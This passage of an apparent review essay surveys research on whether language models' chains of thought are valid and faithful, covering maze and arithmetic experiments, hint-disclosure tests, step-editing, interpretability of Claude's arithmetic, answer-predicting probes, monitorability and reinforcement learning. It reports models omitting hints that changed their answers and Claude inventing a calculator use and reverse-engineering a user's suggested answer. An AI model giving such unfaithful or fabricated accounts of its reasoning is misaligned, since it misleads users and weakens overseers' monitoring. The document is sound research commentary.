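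Steps in ordinary language are hard to check because a sentence can often be read in more than one way. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each path in the training text came after a trace, a record of the steps the A* search algorithm took to find that path.

A* gives every cell it reaches a score of

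$$f = g + h$$

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It always explores the cell with the lowest score next. Suppose the start is (1,3) and the goal is (2,5). The cell above the start, (1,4), scores 1 + 2 = 3, and the cell to the left, (0,3), scores 1 + 4 = 5, so A* explores (1,4) first. The trace records the new cell as "create 1 4 c1 c2", and adds a "close" entry when A* explores it.

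A program replays the model's trace and rejects it at the first wrong entry, such as one that enters a wall, or if it leads to a different path from the one the model gives. After training on 500,000 mazes without loops, a model with about 380 million parameters solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and its trace was valid for 97.7% of those it solved. A model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls solved 56.2%, and its trace was valid for 81.1% of those.

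Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training mazes. Each maze kept its correct path, but the trace before it described a search through some other maze. The table gives the percentage of new mazes that each model solved.

| Training mazes and traces | No loops | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, no traces | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
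| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did about as well as the others on familiar mazes without loops and much better on caves. A second run with different initial parameters gave similar results.

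Since the swapped traces held no information about the right path, these models must have worked it out in their internal activations or while writing the path. It is less clear why the irrelevant traces helped. They may have allowed the network more computation before it wrote the path, as filler tokens can, or taught it general facts about mazes, such as which cells are neighbours. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. When they swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered as it approached 100%. Perhaps a model can learn to rely on its trace or to ignore it, but does worse when the trace is only sometimes relevant.

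Reinforcement learning improved accuracy without making the traces more valid. It raised the swapped-trace model's accuracy on mazes without loops from 83.3% to 99.5%, but the model still produced no valid traces. For the model trained on correct traces and random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

An experiment in the paper's appendix had a different result. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained language model Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the traces written as English sentences.

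| Fine-tuning text | No loops | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the others, because fine-tuning on swapped traces greatly improved on the model's original score of 1.3%. But fine-tuning on paths alone improved it just as much, so the swapped traces added essentially nothing. Correct traces helped a great deal with long corridors, and the model trained on them wrote a valid trace every time it solved a maze of either of those kinds. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen may already have seen maze problems in pretraining and only needed to learn the answer format.

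### The case against calling the steps thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw on this work in *Position* to argue that researchers should stop describing intermediate tokens as thoughts or reasoning traces. They accept that the tokens make answers more accurate, but they object to assuming that the text means the same thing to the model as it does to a human reader.

They also object to treating a long chain of thought as a sign of hard thinking. The model trained on loop-free mazes wrote longer traces for similar mazes that required longer A* searches, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with random walls, the correlation was 0.02. The model solved only five of 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

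As a tentative alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of the tokens as an addition *A* to the task *T* that makes a right answer more likely:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid T + A) > P(\text{correct}\mid T)$$

This formula doesn't require *A* to make sense to a person. When it does, they think the reason may be that models imitate human "cultural routines" in their training data, which is close to premise 4. They worry that readable steps mislead people, and cite their own study, in which seeing a model's steps made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

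Their claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They accept that some passages may correspond to reasoning, and say only that users can't rely on this. They also exempt research into how the tokens help the model itself.

One of their arguments seems too strong. They point out that when DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", the model's next pass differs only by one extra token in its input, and conclude that the word isn't a sign of sudden insight. They may be right about "aha", but the 3 in the cafeteria problem is also just one extra token, and a model can still use it to work out 3 + 6. Whether a token matters depends on how the model uses it afterwards.

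### School problems that a program can check

Kambhampati is also one of the researchers behind *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, released in September 2026, which tests the same idea on arithmetic. It uses iGSM, a program by Tian Ye and colleagues that generates problems in the style of school mathematics. In one of them, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh contains. All numbers wrap round at 23, as on a clock:

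1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

The problem also mentions walruses, which don't affect the answer. Because iGSM builds each problem from a list of quantities and what each one depends on, a program can check whether every step uses the right quantities.

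Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on correct solutions with up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of right answers came with an invalid solution. This share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, while accuracy fell from 98.8% to 58.0%.

Many of the invalid solutions at 23 operations are less strange than that figure suggests. Of the 750, 352 broke the expected format so that the program couldn't read them, and none contained an arithmetic error. In 377, a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the mistake didn't change the value, as when a model adds the number of manatees per marsh instead of the number of salivary glands. Both are 21, and the problem states that they are equal, so the sum is arguably acceptable. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong number by zero. In the remaining 24, the wrong number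 either happened to give the right answer or wasn't used again. The answer could therefore still have come from the written numbers in all 377 cases.

The model also answered correctly more often when its steps were valid. By the paper's counts for problems with 23 operations, it answered correctly after 94% of its valid solutions and 32% of its invalid ones. A program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

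Puduppully and colleagues then changed the training solutions. They trained some models on solutions to other problems, and others on solutions with the tokens of the opening sentences randomly scrambled.

| Solutions in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
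| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Puduppully and colleagues call the swapped solutions "pure ritual" because the model still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. But a model that wrote no steps did better. Unlike in the mazes, irrelevant steps didn't help, and the network worked out the answers without them. It could do this less often as problems got longer. The model without steps correctly answered 94% of problems with seven operations, 58% with ten and 25% with fifteen.

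Light scrambling did little harm, even though no solution from those models passed the checker. The scrambled opening still contained the names and numbers, and the rest of the solution was intact. So a solution can be useful without being entirely valid, but models needed mostly readable, relevant steps to solve long problems.

The study also tests Ye and colleagues' claim that their models showed evidence of planning by computing only the necessary quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on solutions that computed every quantity, the models usually computed unnecessary ones too. The researchers also kept the text of some problems but changed the question to ask about an earlier quantity. For problems generated with 20 operations, this raised the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%, and nearly all the extra steps led towards the original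 question. The model had evidently learned a tendency to work towards the last quantity. Still, about 96% of the correct solutions to the changed questions had no unnecessary steps, so the result weakens the claim without refuting it.

### Mostly true steps without a reward for them

Training that rewards only the final answer does not directly encourage a model to write valid steps. In a 2022 study of school mathematics by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, this kind of training produced about as many right answers as training that also rewarded good steps, but more of its right answers followed wrong steps.

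Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, found that a model's written steps were mostly true after training of this kind. They gave the pretrained model Qwen3-4B logic puzzles with facts, rules and four possible conclusions, only one of which follows. In a simple version, Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, anything with these two properties is a mammal, and no mammal is a bird, so Alice is not a bird. The real puzzles use made-up words for the properties, so knowing about animals doesn't help. The model received a reward of 1 for the right conclusion in the required format and 0 otherwise.

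After training on proofs up to eight levels deep, the model attempted 500 new puzzles four times each and got 1,768 of the 2,000 attempts right. A program extracted about 89,000 statements of the form "Alice is a mammal" or "Alice is not a bird" from the correct solutions, leaving out suppositions. A theorem prover found that 94.6% of these statements followed from the puzzle. In 89.4% of the solutions, the final answer also followed from statements the model had already made. Wang and colleagues think the true share of such solutions is higher, because their method can miss valid arguments that rule out the other three conclusions.

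This is good evidence that a model can learn to write mostly true steps without being rewarded for it. But a statement passes the check if it follows from the puzzle, even if the model made a lucky guess or repeated a fact rather than deriving the statement from earlier ones.

The study also found that more valid steps didn't always come with better general ability. A second model, fine-tuned on correct proofs, made even fewer false statements and solved more new puzzles; 98.2% of its statements followed from the puzzle. But its average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 24.1%, while the rewarded model's rose to 55.7%. Training with random rewards didn't improve the scores, so the gain depended on rewarding right answers. Copying valid proofs evidently taught the second model to write proofs for these puzzles but weakened its other abilities.

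### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers scored the steps. The maze and iGSM studies reject a whole solution for a single mistake, while Wang and colleagues count individual statements. Their correct solutions contained about 50 statements each, so a false rate of 5.4% means nearly three false statements per solution. If mistakes were independent, the share of solutions with none would be

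$$0.946^{50.5} \approx 0.06$$

Mistakes probably cluster in some solutions, so the real share is likely higher than 6%, but many of these solutions would fail the stricter test.

A long solution can easily contain an invalid step even when nearly all its steps are valid. If a solution has 20 steps and each is valid 98% of the time, the whole solution is valid about 67% of the time, close to the 68% that Puduppully and colleagues found among right answers at 23 operations. A maze trace may have 800 entries, and even if each were right 99.9% of the time, fewer than half of such traces would be entirely valid. By the count that Wang and colleagues used, the small models might look more reliable than the models Wang and colleagues tested.

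Scoring can't explain why models trained on swapped traces solved mazes, since those traces were irrelevant from the start. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes have a new layout but the same grid size, while longer iGSM problems need more sequential operations. Since a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, this would explain why the models trained on swapped solutions collapsed on long problems.

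Size and pretraining probably matter too. The pretrained Qwen3-8B was given the same maze task as the small models, but it gained nothing from swapped traces and wrote valid traces for familiar mazes. This comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size, because Qwen3-8B is also about 20 times as large as the other models, and its traces were in English.

Even in pretrained models, right answers and valid steps don't always go together. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions by breaking them into smaller ones. Correct steps led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems, and training on incorrect steps sometimes gave better answers than training on correct ones. In another study that Kambhampati and colleagues cite, a model improved at mathematics after training on solutions full of wrong calculations.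 These results make it unlikely that the effect is limited to small networks and mazes.

The experiments with swapped steps show what a model can learn to do when its training text contains no valid steps. A model trained on valid steps may use them. To test whether it does, researchers have to change its steps and see whether the answer changes.

The swapped-trace maze models nevertheless pose a problem for both sides of the argument from compression to imitation. Premise 4 is true of their chains of thought, which reproduce the form of a search but have nothing to do with the maze being solved. Yet the models find correct paths through mazes they have never seen, so they must compute those paths somewhere other than in the written steps. Showing that a chain of thought is pure imitation therefore does not show that the model made no inference.

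## Whether the written steps show what produced the answer

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it shows what determined the answer. It is valid if each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. A program can check validity from the text alone, but checking faithfulness requires evidence about the model that wrote the text.

Suppose a model solves the cafeteria problem, where the answer is 23 apples minus 20 plus 6. Its chain of thought can have both properties, only the first, only the second, or neither.

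| | Valid steps | Invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model writes 23 − 20 = 3, uses the written 3 to get 9, and answers 9 | The model writes 23 + 20 = 43, uses the written 43 to get 49, and answers 49 |
| **Unfaithful** | The model settles on 9 because the user suggested it, then writes the correct sums | The model settles on 49 because the user suggested it, then writes wrong sums that lead there |

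A valid proof can be unfaithful too, if the model had settled on "true" before writing it because it recognised a famous theorem.

Steps written after the answer is fixed can still be faithful, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). A model might subtract 20 and add 6 internally, then write down those two operations. The text would accurately report the computation without affecting the answer. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) therefore ask three separate questions, which no single test can answer together: whether a model keeps writing after its answer could already be recovered, whether the written steps entail the answer, and whether they influence the computation behind it.

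### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's answer can depend on something absent from its chain of thought. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but the models gave other reasons in their chains of thought.

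Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young later repeated their test on 12 models with downloadable weights:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for instance by saying that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, since the hint presumably caused the switch.
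4. Have another model read each of these chains of thought and judge whether it acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer after seeing a hint, its chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so the models weren't just omitting it for brevity. Further reinforcement learning on right answers raised disclosure rates only modestly before they levelled off.

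Young found disclosure rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's rate was only weakly related to the number of parameters it used per token. The type of hint and the scoring method mattered more. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, Young first searched the chains for phrases that pointed to the hint, such as a mention of the professor, and sent only the chains without them to a panel of three models.

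| What the hint said | Disclosed, by Claude's judgement | Disclosed, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

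Nearly every chain in the second row mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A model can mention a hint and then give a separate argument as its reason for the answer, and judges can differ on whether that counts as disclosure.

Partly for this reason, Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young also used more explicit hints and may have tested an updated version of the model. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about models in general. But both studies found that a chain of thought can omit what changed the answer, even when it reads like a complete solution.

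The test covers only this kind of omission. A model whose answer to one question is swayed by a professor's opinion may reach its next answer by exactly the steps it writes, and the disclosure rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Changing the steps

Editing a model's chain of thought can change its answer, as Lanham and colleagues found with a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned as an assistant. In one of their questions, 30% of an invented people own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2% as the share owning at least four. The researchers then replaced the 24% in its working with 20% and let it continue. It wrote that the answer was 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

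They also cut each chain off after every sentence and asked for an answer at that point. The scores below measure how much the edits changed the model's answers. A score of 0 means the answer was the same wherever the researchers made the edit.

| Task | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
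| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On AQuA, the chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On the easy science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the model was mostly explaining answers it would have given anyway. The LogiQA results show that a model can depend on its steps even when they don't improve its answers.

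Replacing the steps with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over leaving the steps out, so this model didn't benefit from extra tokens alone. Rewording the steps made little difference, which suggests the wording didn't carry a hidden code. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their steps than smaller ones, probably because they could answer more questions without the steps.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern across languages. On knowledge questions, mistakes inserted into the steps affected answers more in languages with less training text, where recalling the answer directly is presumably harder for a model. Reasoning questions showed little of this trend, and cutting the steps short did not produce the same pattern.

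If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts a mistake into its steps, the result is hard to interpret. A pupil who still writes 1,692 after someone has altered her working may have known the answer already, but she may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The test would count both as ignoring the steps. This ambiguity matters more for reasoning models, which often recheck what they have written.

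*Unreliable narrators* (2026), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, concludes from the hint and editing experiments that people shouldn't use chains of thought to ensure safety or rely on them to find the cause of a model's mistakes. The hint tests do show that a reader can't assume a chain is complete. But the answers to the algebra problems often depended on what the steps said, so those steps showed at least part of what determined the answers.

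### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can most easily recognise an unfaithful explanation when they can see what the model did instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They built a more interpretable copy of the network, in which many components respond to a recognisable feature of the text, and traced which components influenced the answer.

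The model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found the same two paths active as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people had written. Pretraining did not show it how to add internally, so it developed its own method.

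This is the clearest evidence that a model's account of its reasoning can be imitation. The model wrote what people usually write after such a question, rather than describing a process it had observed in itself.

The component that combines a final 6 with a final 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum, so the addition itself was not imitation in that sense. In one example, the model predicted 1995 as the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this component with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had learned a piece of arithmetic that it could use in very different texts, much as people use a memorised table of single-digit sums.

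The explanation also came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce it as a chain of thought might. If the model had written "carry the 1" before answering, it could have used those words. Lindsey and colleagues also examined steps written before the answer. For the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched its internal computation, which went through the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

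In another version of the cosine problem, the user wrongly said that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Its chain of thought presented 0.8 as the calculated cosine. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model's steps led to that answer. With the square root, it always arrived at the correct result, whatever the user suggested.

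These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of the computation. They also warn that they can't rule out that the model did a calculation in the cosine problem that they failed to see. The evidence that the model uses two paths for addition is stronger, because changing the components had the predicted effects.

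### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point in a chain of thought at which the answer is settled. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that often need several steps. At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

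- A probe, a small separately trained network, predicted the answer from the model's internal activations.
- The researchers stopped the model and made it answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text so far and judged which answer, if any, the chain had settled on.

If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, the text doesn't show how far the model has got. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On the hard questions, all three began near chance and became more accurate as the chain went on.

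Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the reader improved. A value near zero means they improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. GPT-OSS had a similar difference on the recall questions (0.435) but a larger one on the hard questions (0.227).

One recall question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's eventual answer with more than 90% confidence from the first step. R1 nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the Python 2 answer, and its confidence grew as R1 went through the options. Then R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction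 switched to the correct answer.

The second example suggests that phrases such as "wait" can mark a real change. On the recall questions, Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or wrote of a sudden realisation. They found about 2 per 100 steps in responses where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and about 4.5 per 100 in the others. These steps were therefore more common when the answer was unsettled, though they also appeared when it was settled.

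The timing was less clear. On the recall questions, R1 reconsidered about twice as often shortly after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. That wasn't true on the hard questions, and with GPT-OSS the written reversals tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed with the size of the shift and the number of steps the researchers counted. So reversals are evidence that a model was uncertain somewhere in a response, but a particular "wait" may not mark a change of answer.

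Boppana and colleagues call the text that follows an early settled answer "performative", which may be too strong. A person who is 90% sure of a sum may still check it, and the check isn't a performance just because it usually confirms the first answer. But much of the text did little for accuracy. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on the recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens.

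Parekh and Goyal turned this kind of measurement into a training signal. They define the commitment point *c* as the first step after which a model gives the correct answer when forced to stop. In a chain of *T* steps, the share written after that point is

$$\frac{T-c}{T-1}$$

If a ten-step chain first yields the right answer after step 4, the share is 6/9, or about 67%. The definition is crude because a lucky guess also counts as commitment. On a four-option question, a model guessing at random will be right after the first step a quarter of the time.

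During reinforcement learning, they withheld the reward from chains that a probe flagged for containing too much text of this kind. On programming problems, the share of flagged chains fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A separate language model, without access to the probe's scores, rated 73% of the new chains as faithful, up from 49%. But with one answer per problem, the final model solved 18.3% of the problems, compared with 21.4% for a model trained in the ordinary way. How much text a chain contains after the answer is settled therefore depends partly on what developers reward.

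### Whether reasoning happens in the text

If a model often settles its answer before writing it, its reasoning may not happen in the written steps. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), Wenshuo Wang argues that researchers should look for reasoning in the model's changing internal activations and treat the text as a partial report of it.

Wang compares this view with two others. The first is that the answer comes mainly from the written steps, and the second is that models benefit mostly from extra computation, whatever form it takes. Unfaithful chains count against the first. The second doesn't explain why particular activations predict whether an answer will be right, or why changing a few of them can improve a model's reasoning without any written steps.

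Wang also compared three kinds of methods on three models: those that change the internal activations, those that use visible steps, and those that use extra computation for search or repeated attempts. Each method used the same total amount of computation.

| Task | Best kind of method | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Changing activations | 1.9 points |
| Questions that required a written search plan | Visible steps | 2.3 points |
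| Harder mathematics | More computation | 3.4 points |
| Programming | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

On the school problems, corrupting the text while keeping the important activations did less damage than removing the activations while keeping the text. The reverse was true when the model had to follow a written plan. Wang therefore defends the internal view only as a default, a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The margins are also small, and a model left alone may not use the method that works best for a task.

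The internal view and the textual view also overlap. When a model writes 3 and then works out 3 + 6, its activations produce the 3, and the written 3 shapes the activations that produce the 9. It would be odd to count only the activations or only the text as part of the reasoning.

A stronger reply is that a model has to use its text to solve long problems. The theorems on written steps imply that a standard transformer must write down intermediate results to carry out hundreds of operations in order. It doesn't need to for 36 + 59, which is short enough to finish in one pass.

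This fits the experiments, in which editing the steps mattered most on algebra problems and R1's answers emerged gradually on hard science questions. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made a similar argument about safety in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), and Wang accepts it for tasks that require explicit intermediate computation. But the argument shows only that the model must write something it can use, not that a person would read the text correctly or that the text mentions every influence on the answer.

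The reply also depends on the architecture. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more sequential computation before writing a token. Several safety experts told Fortune their main worry was that other companies might follow OpenAI, take the technique further and build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

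Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### Why faithfulness doesn't settle whether a model infers

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its internal method, but that method gave the right sum and reused components that also worked in other texts. Even the false cosine came from a correct calculation. The model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, the number that would lead to the user's answer, then presented it as the cosine.

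People also misreport how they reach conclusions. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by its quality and denied that position had mattered. Their explanations were wrong, but that doesn't mean they couldn't reason. Amii says we can usually trust people's words to match their thoughts, in contrast to those of language models, but experiments like this one suggest that the contrast is less sharp.

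A faithful chain can also record a shortcut. A model that writes "the attached data lists C, so I will answer C" has disclosed what determined its answer and would pass the hint test, but it hasn't worked out the answer from the question. Similarly, a pupil who writes that she remembers 47 × 36 = 1,692 from her textbook has truthfully reported how she got the answer, but she hasn't done the multiplication.

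A low disclosure rate is therefore weak support for premise 4, which says that chains of thought only reproduce patterns from human text. A chain that leaves something out may still contain steps that helped produce the answer. The editing tests are more relevant because they can show that a written number, such as 24%, affects the answer. Even then, the model may have copied the method from its training text, as the pupil learned long multiplication from a book.

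## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the reasoning patterns in the corpus

The argument from compression to imitation starts from models trained to predict human text. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a right answer even if the steps don't resemble anything a person has written. Such a model could in principle develop methods that aren't in its corpus, so premise 4, that a chain of thought only reproduces patterns from human text, needs a separate defence for reasoning models. The usual defence is that RLVR only makes a model more likely to write certain solutions it could already write.

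### What one update does

In each update, the model samples a group of solutions, say 16, and the algorithm makes the right ones slightly more probable and the wrong ones slightly less. Nobody supplies a good solution to copy, so the model has to come across one by itself. If *R*(*y*) is the reward for solution *y*, training tries to increase the average reward, and the direction in which it moves the parameters is

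$$\nabla J = \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The last factor is the change that would make solution *y* to problem *x* more probable. The formula weights this change by the solution's current probability, so a correct solution that the model almost never writes has almost no effect. In practice, the algorithm estimates the sum from the sampled group, and solutions outside the group contribute nothing. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, 97% of groups of 16 will contain at least one success. If it solves the problem in 2% of attempts, 28% of groups will, and if it solves it once in 100,000 attempts, only about one group in 6,000 will.

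An update can still make solutions the model didn't sample more probable, because solutions share steps. Suppose a hard problem needs two steps, and the model takes each of them 1% of the time, so it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model will solve the hard problem in a quarter of its attempts. A single update directly strengthens only what the model samples, but thousands of successive updates aren't limited to what the base model would have sampled.

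### Right at least once in many attempts

To find solutions that a model can write but rarely does, researchers let it try many times. They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled solutions is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that finds a solution in 2% of its samples has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98<sup>256</sup>, or about 99%. Since nobody knows *p* exactly, researchers draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of *k* of them would include a correct one:

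$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

They then average the result over all the problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with RLVR did much better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the base models often caught up or overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mainly helps a model find solutions that were already within the base model's reach more efficiently.

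A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256 if training makes its answers less varied. For example, a base model might solve one problem in 20% of its attempts and another in 2%. If training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with RLVR and drew 512 solutions per problem from each model.

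| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after RLVR | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after RLVR | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

The base models caught up, which is good evidence that the trained models' advantage disappears with more attempts. But the base models' lead at 256 attempts is fewer than two problems out of 120, which is too small to be good evidence that training made the models worse.

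Some of the base models' successes after many attempts may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, warns that large values of *k*, the number of attempts, can reward lucky answers, and recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the correct solutions, as Yue and colleagues did. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that RLVR encourages correct reasoning and can extend what a model can solve.

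Another reply is that most experiments stop training too early. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. This is plausible because a model needs time to master the easier steps before it can sample harder combinations of them.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 29 questions from the school benchmark GSM8K that a small mathematics model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. When sampled 64 times on each question, the base model solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. The researchers had counted a question as unsolved if the base model's most probable response was wrong, so these were mostly questions it could nearly do. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems that a base model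 solves once in a million attempts.

### Getting the gain without the training

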